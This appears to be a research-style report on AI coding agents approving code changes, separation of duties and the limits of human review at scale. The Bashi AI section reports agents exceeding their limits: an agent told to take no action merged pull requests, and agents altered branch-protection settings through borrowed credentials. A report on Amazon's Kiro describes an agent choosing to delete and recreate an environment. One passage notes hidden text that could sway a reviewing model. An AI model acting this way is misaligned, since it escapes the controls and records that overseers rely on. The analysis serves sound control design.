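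The review agent divides the work among sub-agents. One checks whether the pull request describes the problem well, and another checks that the code matches the description. Others look at safety, logic and known bad patterns. The agent also traces how a change affects code elsewhere. In a test on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line edit to on-screen text. Intercom's engineers thought this was a mistake until they found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the codebase. Any engineer can ask for a human review, and the engineer who ships a change remains accountable for it and must be ready to reverse it.

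Intercom first piloted its approval system on just over 100 pull requests. It didn't have to revert (undo) any of them, and the 75th-percentile approval time was 6 to 16 times faster. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the code for 497 pull requests that Intercom's system approved and released. For AI-written code in general, Intercom reports a backend revert rate of 0.53%, against 5.39% for code written by people. On the frontend, the rates were 0.22% for AI-written code and 2.00% for code written by people. Over the nine months in which Intercom doubled its deployments, downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%.

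The speed gain is convincing, but the pilot is too small to show much about safety. If the true revert rate were 3%, about one in twenty pilots of 100 changes would still have no reverts. At the 0.53% rate that Intercom reports for AI-written backend code, more than half would have none.

The larger comparison sorts changes by who wrote them, not who approved them, so it doesn't measure AI review. If agents drive 93% of pull requests and AI approves 19%, then people approved roughly four in five of the agent-driven ones. The low revert rate for AI-written code may be due as much to those human reviewers as to the automated one. The two groups of changes probably also differ in difficulty. Engineers may give agents the routine work and keep the awkward changes, which are more likely to go wrong whoever reviews them. A revert count also misses some errors, because engineers often fix a fault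 with another change and some faults go unnoticed for months.

A fair test would randomly assign comparable AI-written changes to a human or an automated approver and follow both groups for the same length of time. Some changes could contain deliberate faults, to see which approver catches them. Intercom points out that people had approved the product changes that caused its past outages. This shows that human reviewers are fallible, but not whether they miss more faults than automated ones.

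Intercom writes that it involved its auditor, Schellman, before expanding the system, and worked with the firm to confirm that the automated reviews and the evidence they leave meet the requirements of its frameworks. It names SOC 2, ISO 27001, the US health-privacy law HIPAA, the AI management standard ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Every AI approval is labeled, and Intercom keeps the review comments, decision, test results and merge in searchable records.

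This is the client's description of what its auditor confirmed. It does not quote Schellman or state what conditions satisfied the firm. Agreement on a design before rollout also falls short of a Type 2 opinion. Other auditors might not agree, and the AICPA has doubts about the quality of some SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert about engagements with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures. The article names no firm and gives no reason to doubt Schellman, but it suggests that one clean SOC 2 report is weak evidence that automated approval meets the criteria.

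### Copilot approvals on GitHub

In September 2026 GitHub, the code-hosting platform, made a similar arrangement available to companies that have not built their own. Its AI assistant, Copilot, already reviewed pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, each review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment alone does not affect merging, but an administrator can turn on a separate setting that lets Copilot submit approvals that count toward the number a repository requires. A change could then merge without a human approver if the repository requires only one approval and has no other restriction. Anthropic's Code Review tool left approval to people when it launched.

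The setting is off by default. An enterprise administrator can keep it off everywhere or let each organization decide, and an organization can leave the decision to individual repositories. Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If someone adds commits after Copilot approves a change, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would, and Copilot must review the change again.

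The path limit lets a company put the low-risk position into practice without relying on the model to judge risk. The lender could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages and nothing else. But a path is only a rough guide to risk, because one settings folder might hold both the color of a button and the rate table that the interest program reads. The lender would have to keep harmless and dangerous settings under separate paths.

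### A typo, a payment calculation and an access rule

Suppose an agent corrects "intrest" to "interest" on the lender's help page. Under the attestation view, a person still has to approve the change, though understanding it takes a few seconds. The other two positions allow a model to approve it, and they are more convincing here because the human check takes more attention than it is worth. A rule allowing this should cover spelling fixes in particular folders, not "text changes" in general. Intercom's one-line edit looked just as harmless, and a single wrong digit on a page that quotes loan terms could mislead borrowers.

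Next, the agent changes the order in which the program applies a borrower's payment to fees, interest and principal. The attestation view requires an approver who understands both the code and the loan contracts, which may take two people. Under the low-risk view, a person must also approve the change. Under the controlled-decision view, a model could approve it if the rule's owner had included such changes and specified the checks, such as comparing the results with loans the accounting department had calculated by hand. An auditor could accept that design in principle, but it would be hard to defend today because Intercom's figures do not show that an automated approver catches such errors as well as a competent person does. If the software handles card data and the lender reviews its code manually, PCI DSS requires a person other than the author to review the change and an accountable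 individual to approve its release.

The last change edits one line of an access rule and lets a support team read all customer records. A limit on the size of pull requests would not stop such a small change. Under the attestation view, the approver must know what the records contain and why the team needs them. A company that takes the low-risk view should keep access rules off the list of paths a model may approve. The controlled-decision view is more permissive, but its supporters could reasonably treat removing access differently from widening it. A model might approve removing access for people who have left, where the rule is simple and a mistake locks someone out, while a person approves any change that widens access.

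Some access rules also determine what the approving model may do. If the agent proposes adding the payment folder to the paths Copilot may approve, a person has to decide, even under the controlled-decision view. That view depends on people owning the rules, and they would no longer own them if the model could approve changes to them.

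## Separation of duties when agents use people's accounts

Companies usually forbid authors to approve their own changes, whether they let a model approve changes or require a person. Code platforms enforce this rule by comparing accounts. If one account opened the pull request and another approved it, the platform treats the change as the work of two parties. An agent that uses an employee's login can pass this check even when no second person has looked at the change.

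### Error, fraud and override

A developer at the lender who misreads the rate table will probably misread it the same way when she checks her own code, but a colleague reading it fresh may notice the mistake. A dishonest developer who wants the interest program to skip his own loan needs a reviewer who misses the change or colludes with him. A manager who wants a change live before the quarter closes can't push it through alone if someone else has to approve it.

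The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, treats separation of duties mainly as a safeguard against dishonesty and override of controls. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* tells managers to consider dividing up IT work so that nobody is in charge of every critical stage, such as designing, testing and implementing a new system. A neighboring provision protects against honest error by requiring independent review of changes to existing systems. According to GAO's *The Green Book*, the current edition of the standards took effect with fiscal year 2026. Federal executive agencies must follow it, and other organizations may adopt it.

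GAO acknowledges that separation of duties cannot absolutely prevent override, because employees may collude. Control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a widely used catalog from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly seeks to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". With duties separated, a wrongdoer has to recruit somebody else, who may refuse or report the attempt.

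### An account as a stand-in for a person

Software can check only accounts, not the people using them. NIST's control IA-2, reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires an organization to identify each user uniquely and to associate that identity with "processes acting on behalf of those users". This worked well when the process was a text editor or a nightly backup, because the software did what its user told it to. Under the same rule, a coding agent using a developer's login acts as the developer, even when the agent itself decides which files to edit or whether to approve a colleague's work.

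Two NIST specialists, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warn against letting agents use people's accounts in NIST's *Back to the Future*. They observe that people commonly give agents their own credentials, or run agents on their own machines under their local accounts. The agent can then impersonate the user and do everything the user is allowed to do. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show that a particular person took an action and cannot credibly deny it. Auditors depend on non-repudiation when they read a name on an approval.

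Amazon ran into the problem in December 2025, when an incident involving its coding agent Kiro interrupted a service that customers use to track their cloud costs. Two months later, the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not. According to TechTarget, an anonymous source told the newspaper that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment.

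Amazon disputed the story, blaming a misconfigured role that it said could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or manual action. It also denied that a second event had affected its cloud business. But the two accounts of the December incident are largely compatible. In Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company says that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and an agent that inherits an engineer's permissions also inherits any that were granted by mistake. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which restores a second party to the process whether a person or an agent makes the first mistake.

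### Whether two agents are two parties

A team can have one agent write a change and another review it. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents agents may rely on, has a typical rule for this situation. The principal (any person or program with its own identity in the system) who publishes a version must differ from the one who wrote it. The software enforces this when it changes a document's status, so a faulty user interface can't bypass the rule. But the rule requires only that the two identities differ, and whether that is enough depends on what the agents have in common and which danger the company is worried about.

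Agents that share credentials provide no separation of duties. If one agent writes a change and another approves it through the same developer's login, a platform that blocks self-approval will stop them. It won't stop them if they use two employees' logins, because the change and the approval then appear to come from different people.

Two agents with their own accounts may still have the same operator. The dishonest developer can then tell one agent to leave his loan out of the calculation and the other to approve the result, without an accomplice. This fails GAO's test because one individual controls every stage. NIST's AC-5 is looser. It refers to dividing functions among different "individuals or roles", so a company could argue that a writing agent and a reviewing agent hold different roles. That reading is consistent with the wording but defeats the control's purpose, because one person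 could commit the abuse without colluding with anyone.

Agents that different people control may also run on the same model. This matters more for error than for fraud. If the model misunderstands how the lender's contracts define a quarter, the reviewing agent will probably make the same mistake. To commit fraud, a wrongdoer has to influence somebody else's agent. Text hidden in the change might do that, and if it works on one copy of a model, it may well work on the other. Fresh instructions help, and human colleagues share assumptions too, so a common model does not make the review worthless. A different supplier's model might fail in different places, but a company would have to measure the difference. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that work across organizations, would make every action attributable to both the agent's identity and the model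 behind it, so an auditor could at least see when author and reviewer were the same model.

Some divisions of labor work even between copies of one model, because they limit what each agent can do and don't depend on its judgment. *L3M* (2026), a platform for agents that extend their own abilities, includes an example in which one agent can build a program but not run it, and another can run it but not change it. The lender could similarly block its coding agent from accessing the live system and its deployment agent from editing code. Neither agent could then both write and release a change, but this split would not show whether the interest calculation is right.

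### The Bashi AI study

Bashi AI is a London startup whose software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for credit funds. Prospective clients asked how it protected those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit and had to explain how every change reached its product. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), written by the company's technical lead, examines twelve weeks of its records to find out what could be proved from those records.

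The engineering team consisted of Manji, who led it, and two software engineers. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. One session coordinated the work and ran merges, another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used Manji's account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests, and the engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts.

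Bashi AI required approval from an account other than the author's and a passing automated check before a change could enter the main branch. It chose the second account's approval, which CC8.1 does not require, as the evidence it would show an auditor.

Between July 21 and October 16, 2026, the team merged 786 pull requests. Manji links 657 of them, or 84%, to agents. Of these, 229 had an agent's marker in a commit or the description. The other 428 had no marker but came from the lead's account, where agents opened nearly all pull requests. Saved transcripts of the agents' sessions support this inference, since an agent had opened 330 of the 342 unmarked pull requests that Manji could check. The transcripts go back only to September 14 because the software deletes them after about 30 days.

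### Testing one pull request

A merge passes Manji's test if the exact version merged meets two conditions. An account other than the author's must have approved that version before the merge, and no later review or dismissal may have cancelled the approval. The required check must also have passed on that version before the merge. The version matters because a commit made after the approval adds code that the approver never saw.

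One typical pull request came from an engineer's account and changed 922 lines in four commits, all with agent markers. After the required check passed, a script updated the branch with the latest main code. This created a new version, so the earlier check result no longer counted for the test. The other engineer's account approved the new version, the check ran on it and passed, and the lead's account merged it about 40 seconds later. The pull request meets both conditions. The records identify the author's and approver's accounts, the version, the result and the time, but they don't show who decided to approve or merge.

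One pull request from October 14 was merged without a current approval or a passing check. It belonged to a stack, a chain of pull requests each built on the one below. One engineer approved the whole stack between 17:05 and 17:15. At 17:16 an agent began merging the stack together, completing seven merges in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so when the agent merged this one at 17:16:56, the approval was for an older version. The check on the merged version began at 17:27:29, more than ten minutes after the merge, so the merge still counts as a failure even though the check eventually passed. The merge didn't break the company's rule, which covered only the main and production branches. Before the combined change entered the main branch, the engineer approved it and it passed the check.

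### 263 merges, 71 approvals from an agent

Until September 27, administrators could merge without approval, and 103 of 391 merges passed the test. These counts leave out routine updates by a dependency bot. During a five-day transition, 41 of 59 passed. From October 3 the company kept enforcement on, and all 263 merges into the main branch passed.

The result looks less reassuring once the approvals are sorted by who submitted them.

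| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The technical lead's, used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| The technical lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with agent markers | 57 |
| The technical lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, without markers | 14 |

In 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using the lead's account. In 57 of those, the change also carried agent markers, so an agent helped write the code and an agent submitted the approval, but GitHub's records show two people. An auditor who sampled 40 merges at random would draw about 11 of the 71, and each would pass the usual check that the approver was not the author.

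According to Manji, the lead made some of these 71 decisions and an agent passed them on. In other cases, the lead left the decision to an agent with instructions to review the change critically. Manji kept no record of which decisions were the lead's, and it is impossible to tell from GitHub's records or the transcripts. If an auditor asked why the company had accepted one of these changes, the lead might not know whether a person had decided to accept it. The lead would still be accountable because they set up the arrangement and could stop it.

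The problem is that an agent's approval can be indistinguishable from a person's, as it was from the lead's at Bashi AI, not that a model may have approved a change. Intercom labels its AI approvals, so an auditor can decide whether CC8.1 permits them. Manji proposes that companies disclose such approvals in the system description of their SOC 2 reports and support each one with a record showing that a person with authority owned the decision.

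Written instructions were a weak substitute for limits on access. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents but fully enforced only three of them by technical means. The agents' borrowed credentials also let them change the settings that protect the main branch, and they did so several times.

### What the two engineers say they check

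Manji also asked the two engineers, whom the study calls E1 and E2, five questions. E1 gave a 3 out of 5 and E2 a 4 when asked whether they read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. They gave the same ratings when asked whether these reviews took as much effort as reviewing a colleague's work. They were less sure they could tell when an agent had prepared a pull request opened from another person's account, with E1 giving a 2 and E2 a 3.

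E1 also used agents to review changes. The agents read the change, ran the tests and drafted the review, then E1 checked their findings and decided whether to post the draft. Humans alone therefore did not review all of the 192 merges that rested on an engineer's approval. E1 does describe a human decision behind each review, while the lead's account does not. A person who checks only what an agent found may miss whatever the agent missed.

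Both engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values. E1 caught a test that failed in three of five runs on a local machine even though the automated check had passed. Shortly after the study period, E1 approved two pull requests on the condition that the team fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, so the approval record omitted the condition even though a person had clearly made the decision. The lead's account merged both changes without the fix.

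The two answers from people the author manages are illustrations, not a survey of engineers. The study covers one startup and one repository, with two weeks of full enforcement, so the 27% share is weak evidence about other companies. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The transcripts came only from Manji's machine, so they can't show whether agents also submitted the engineers' approvals. No auditor has assessed the evidence, and outsiders cannot inspect the confidential records. But one clear case is enough to show that an ordinary approval record cannot distinguish a person from an agent on that person's account, and this finding should hold on any platform where agents use people's accounts.

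### Who executes a merge and who decides

In a much larger study, *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) traced 29,585 pull requests from five AI coding tools in public repositories, mostly from mid-2025. They recorded which account started each pull request and which account merged it. Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, but automated accounts performed only 54 merges across all five tools, 0.24% of the total.

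Chung and Hassan then traced each of those 54. In 33, a person had reviewed the change before a bot completed the merge, so the bot had carried out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. An agent might have decided to merge them, or a person might have set the repository to merge anything that passed its tests, but the same event appears in the logs either way.

Chung and Hassan treat the 21 merges as an upper limit on how often agents decided for themselves, which holds only if agents use accounts that identify them. They classified accounts by type and name, so most of Bashi AI's agent-run merges would count as human because they carry the technical lead's name. The same problem may affect their finding that people started more than 95% of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code, if those tools committed code under their users' names. Their figures are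 good evidence about which accounts merge code, but weaker evidence that people still make the decisions.

Suppliers differ on how much an agent may do without a person. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation and contract terms of four coding tools. Two require a person to act at merge, one only advises it, and the fourth, Cursor, describes an agent that can approve changes below a risk threshold the customer sets. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions. Farrag and Saber found no record in any of the documentation that would show a user had evaluated them. Other readers refuted five of their eight original claims that something was missing, so this kind of finding calls for some caution, but it agrees with what Manji found in one company's actual records.

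### Conflicts across several systems

Even agents with proper accounts and narrow permissions can produce a bad result together. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed technology company with agents in four business systems. One closed sales in Salesforce, one posted revenue in Oracle, one bought outside services in SAP, and one updated commissions in Workday. Every access review passed because no agent held conflicting rights within its own system. After nine months, internal auditors found 87 deals on which the company had paid more in commission than it earned after outside costs.

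Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which advises companies on such controls, and they give no details that would let a reader check the case. The company had left no one to look at a deal as a whole, but nobody used the combination to cheat, so this is not a classic breach of separated duties. Still, the general point is sound and older than AI. NIST notes in AC-5 that violations can span systems and tells organizations to consider all their systems together.

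The same gap can occur in a chain of software changes. At the lender, one agent might turn a customer complaint into a ticket, another write the code, a third approve it and a fourth deploy it, each in a different tool. Each agent would be acting within its permissions, yet the change could go live without anyone at the lender having wanted it. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend testing separation of duties across the whole chain and giving each transaction an identifier that stays with it across systems. They would also put the software that coordinates the agents under change control, because anyone who edits it can change all the duties at once.

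### Giving agents their own identities

When an agent has its own account, the records no longer show its actions as an employee's. NIST's specialists want agents to have unique identifiers and credentials tied to the person or system that operates them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the credentials should have a defined scope, expire, and be non-transferable, and that agents should carry proof of who authorized them. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) calls for a separate identity for each running instance of an agent, so that two copies working on the same day remain distinguishable.

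There is no settled standard for how companies should do all this. NIST took up the subject in February 2026 with a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asks industry and government how organizations should identify and control agents that act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST plans further publications. Companies can already use established methods for issuing narrow, short-lived credentials, and NIST's specialists urge them not to wait.

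A separate identity shows who acted but not who decided. The bots behind Chung and Hassan's 21 unexplained merges had their own accounts, but those accounts didn't show who had decided to merge. Separate identities also don't make two agents independent if one developer runs both. To ensure independence, the company has to record each agent's operator and treat the operator as a party to whatever the agent does. GitHub applies a version of this rule to its own coding agent. According to Manji, approval from the person who requested a change does not count toward the required reviews. An identity can also remain in use after the arrangement behind it has changed. The Singapore document calls for a new check when the model changes, and for a policy on agents that persist after the session in which somebody authorized them.

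### Reserving approval for people

A company that wants human approvals has to stop agents' approvals from counting. Giving an agent its own account is not enough on GitHub, because the permission to open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji suggests requiring approval from a "code owner" and listing only people as code owners. Agents could still comment. L3M's platform similarly allows only humans to approve certain reusable procedures for agents to run.

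This works only if no agent can use the listed person's credentials. An agent on an approver's computer could use the approver's logged-in account and recreate the Bashi AI problem even under a stricter rule. Manji therefore treats a decision record as independent evidence only when it comes through a channel that the agent cannot use. The company should also define what a person's approval means. For E1, it meant checking the agents' findings and accepting the change without reading every line. Reserving the approval button for a person doesn't ensure that they check even the findings. A company that lets a model approve some changes, as GitHub's Copilot setting allows, can require human approval for the rest and count the model's approvals separately.

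### Keeping control settings away from agents

An approval rule offers little protection if the party it restrains can turn it off. NIST's catalog calls for preventing users without special privileges from disabling or altering security controls, and it applies least privilege to both users and software that acts for them. A coding agent needs to be able to read code, propose changes and perhaps merge approved ones, but not to change who must approve them. In L3M, an agent can grant rights to agents it has started but never to itself.

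Someone must still be able to change the settings. At Bashi AI, the lead could write, approve and merge changes and also alter the rules, which Manji recognizes as a weakness "with or without agents". Removing the agents' access to the settings would still leave the lead free to override the control, and a three-person team has few other people who could prevent it. Where separation is impractical, GAO says managers should design other controls. A small company could send every change in the protection settings to a founder or outside adviser who does not write code, and have that person ask for the reason. The changes would have to be recorded in a log that neither the lead nor the agents could edit.

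Three days after the study period ended, Bashi AI's agents were still working through the lead's account. Before the SOC 2 auditor tested the controls, Manji planned to give the agents their own identities and prevent them from giving the human approval or changing the settings.

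## Whether human review of every change still works

If only people can approve changes, every approval is human, but that doesn't show that the reviewers would stop a bad change. Whether they would depends on who they are, what they look for and how many changes reach them each day. Agents can raise the number of changes much faster than a company can add reviewers.

### What makes a review effective

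The PCAOB's closest guidance, *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), covers management review controls, in which a manager typically compares recorded amounts with expected ones and investigates significant differences. PCAOB staff wrote it after inspectors repeatedly found auditors who had not tested such controls sufficiently. The alert sets no rules and concerns reviews of figures rather than code, but one of its points applies equally well to a pull request: checking that someone signed off on a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the control works.

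The staff's main concern is precision, meaning whether the review would catch an error large enough to matter. A review is generally more precise when it examines detail instead of totals, when people perform it consistently, and when it bears directly on the risk. Someone who reads each change to the lender's interest program can catch more than a manager who approves a week's changes as a batch. But a reviewer who comments only on variable names does nothing to reduce the risk of miscalculated interest. Precision also depends on having a definite expectation and a threshold for investigating departures from it. A reviewer who has worked out what three sample loans should earn, instead of just expecting the code to "look right", will notice if one is off by a day's interest.

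Code review works as a control only if the reviewer is competent and independent of the author, has enough time and a standard for what to challenge, and leaves some evidence of having challenged it. The reviewer also needs reliable information, and agents now write many of the descriptions that reviewers read first. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. An agent links a small change to a screen to an unrelated issue, and the author accepts the link. Other agents then summarize the change in the wrong context and pick reviewers with the wrong expertise.

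In the alert's worked example, branch controllers compare monthly expenses with the previous year's figures and a forecast, then discuss significant differences with the chief financial officer. The auditor assesses the controllers' competence, repeats some of the comparisons, and checks whether the controllers found the same differences and what the company did about them. For code review, the auditor could have an expert independently review a few approved changes and compare the results with the original reviews. The PCAOB's AS 2201 also lists changes in transaction volume among the factors that affect a control's risk. By the same reasoning, a review process that worked for 30 changes a day needs to be tested again when agents raise the number to 500.

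### 125 hours of review a day

If a company makes 500 changes a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes 125 hours. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research showing that developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. That is 48 to 72 minutes of an eight-hour day, so the company would need between 104 and 156 developers to review every change. At 15 minutes per review, a developer who approves 60 changes a day would need 15 hours.

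Suppose the company has 40 reviewers who can each spare an hour a day. At 15 minutes per change, they can properly review 160 of the day's 500 changes. If the other 340 wait, the backlog reaches 1,700 after a five-day week, which is more than ten days' work for the reviewers. If the reviewers clear everything on the day it arrives, they have 4.8 minutes per change. If they keep to 15 minutes without letting a backlog build, they must choose which 160 changes to read, and no person reads the rest. The company could also hire more reviewers or slow the agents down, though it probably adopted agents to speed up.

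The fifteen-minute average depends partly on what the change's author supplies. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about AI-written pull requests. It uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a change arrives without a rationale, adequate validation or a clear owner. Requiring all three would shorten some reviews, but the company would have to cut the average by two-thirds to review all 500 changes in 40 hours.

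### What happened at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a business-software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

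The company responded by having people review only some changes and skim some of those. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a substantive human review, meaning one that included a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully and found no problems, but the auditor has only the sign-off as evidence.

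Reverts and follow-up fixes did not increase as a share of the work. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up, because reverts miss many defects. Intercom's revert rates have the same limitation. Still, the result weakens the case for having a human read every change. If the reviews that disappeared had been catching many serious faults, some of those faults should have surfaced, unless the AI reviewers caught them instead.

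### What people write on agents' pull requests

Human review was inconsistent in public repositories even for changes that people wrote. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Of the 12,975 that were reviewed, 58.8% were reviewed only by agents, 10.1% only by people, and 31.1% by both. People therefore visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

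The 61.4% figure overstates how often pull requests went unreviewed, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if somebody approved it without commenting. They also compared 9,616 agent-written pull requests with 5,574 human-written ones from the same repositories. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, but it gives no sign that reviewers neglect agents' work more than people's.

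The content of the comments differed more. On agents' pull requests, 25.9% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on pull requests that people wrote. Most other human comments fell into a "human review" category that included both detailed criticism and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). An auditor looking for evidence that reviewers challenged the changes would have to read the comments rather than count them, because many contain no challenge.

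### Experiments on over-trust

Repository records rarely show whether a reviewer accepted something wrong, so researchers have planted errors to find out. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The experimenters varied the complexity of the code and whether a label named a human or an AI as the author. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers may therefore be least reliable on changes to complex code, which most need review, whether a human or an AI wrote the change.

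People may check code more carefully when they know that AI wrote it. In a laboratory study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues, those who knew searched and verified more, but also had a higher workload. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that labeling the code as AI-written did not itself verify it. An experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants shows over-trust more directly, although it tested writing code rather than reviewing it. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

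Laboratory results may not carry over to work on live systems. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) acknowledges that its participants did not own the code and faced no real consequences for accepting a bad recommendation. Developers may be more careful with their employer's systems, but they may also rush because other changes are waiting.

Practitioners say they are more careful with AI-written changes. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% required more evidence before approving one, and 43.9% would block it if doubts remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written change. Data from the company that He and colleagues studied offer some support. After the company set its productivity target, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, after adjustment for size,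 author and month. Although people reviewed a smaller share of all changes, the overloaded reviewers did not simply approve AI's work without scrutiny.

### AI reviewers at Anthropic and Cloudflare

Anthropic built an AI reviewer because its engineers were producing three times as much code as a year earlier and reviewers were only skimming many pull requests. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The tool's agents search for bugs in parallel, try to filter out false alarms and rank the rest by severity. They report findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and on 31% of those with fewer than 50. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said they would not have caught it.

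Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This measures false alarms, not missed faults, so a tool that reported only the most obvious bugs would score well. The rise from 16% to 54% presumably includes the tool's own comments, so it shows that either a person or the tool reads more changes closely, but not that people read them more closely.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lets its AI reviewer approve and block changes. The company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialized agents that send their findings to a coordinating model. The coordinator discards duplicates and doubtful findings and applies a written rubric. It approves a change with a few warnings if nothing threatens the live system, withdraws its approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and blocks the change if it finds a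 critical fault. The rubric gives an auditor a written standard for which changes get challenged, which many teams of human reviewers probably lack.

In the 30 days to April 9, 2026, Cloudflare's AI review system reviewed 48,095 proposed changes, with a median time of 3 minutes 39 seconds per review. Engineers overrode it on 288 of them, or 0.6%, by typing "break glass". The low override rate suggests that the system seldom blocks work engineers urgently want to release. It is weak evidence about the faults that get through, especially since the rubric deliberately favors approval. Cloudflare writes that, with current models, the system does not replace human review, because AI reviewers struggle with the reasons behind a design, effects on other systems and subtle timing faults.

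### Monperrus's case against mandatory human review

Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that companies should stop requiring human review for most changes. Monperrus presents no new experiment and draws his premises from existing research:

1. Agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost and higher throughput.
2. Having agents write code while people must review it gives no real assurance and does not scale.
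3. The cost of mandatory human review now exceeds its benefit.

He concludes that an independent agent should review agent-written code, and that people should step in when the agent is uncertain or a change exceeds a set risk threshold.

The goals in Monperrus's premise are finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of the code. He notes that human reviewers often miss deep logical bugs, while agents have gone from solving under 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software issues, to more than 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench tests whether agents can repair reported faults, which is a different task from noticing an unreported fault in someone else's change. His more direct evidence is research that found AI review comments comparable to those of trained people in a significant fraction of cases. He doesn't argue separately about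 team awareness, and he concedes that some informal conversation between colleagues might be lost.

The premise about scaling is the strongest, and the capacity calculation supports it. The claim that human review gives no real assurance goes too far. Monperrus says that reviews of agents' code become rubber stamps, but the paper he cites for this dates from 2015, before coding agents existed. The extra comments that He and colleagues found on AI-authored changes also count against the claim. Even if people cannot carefully review 500 changes a day, they might still be able to review 50.

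Whether AI review is cheaper than human review depends on the tool. If a human reviewer costs $100 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $25. Anthropic's tool generally costs $15 to $25 per review and takes about 20 minutes, so it saves little money, though it saves people's time. Cloudflare pays an average of $1.19 per review and reviews each change 2.7 times, or about $3.20 per change. The benefits are much harder to compare because neither company reports how many faults its reviewers miss.

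### Intent, shared blind spots and accepting the risk

A human reviewer may know requirements that appear in neither the code nor the description of a change. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, in every run. When finding the bugs required knowledge of a particular business or field and the reviewers had no specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the field and the model. The experiments were small, and newer models may do better. But even a more capable model cannot check code against a rule that exists only in a loan contract it has never seen.

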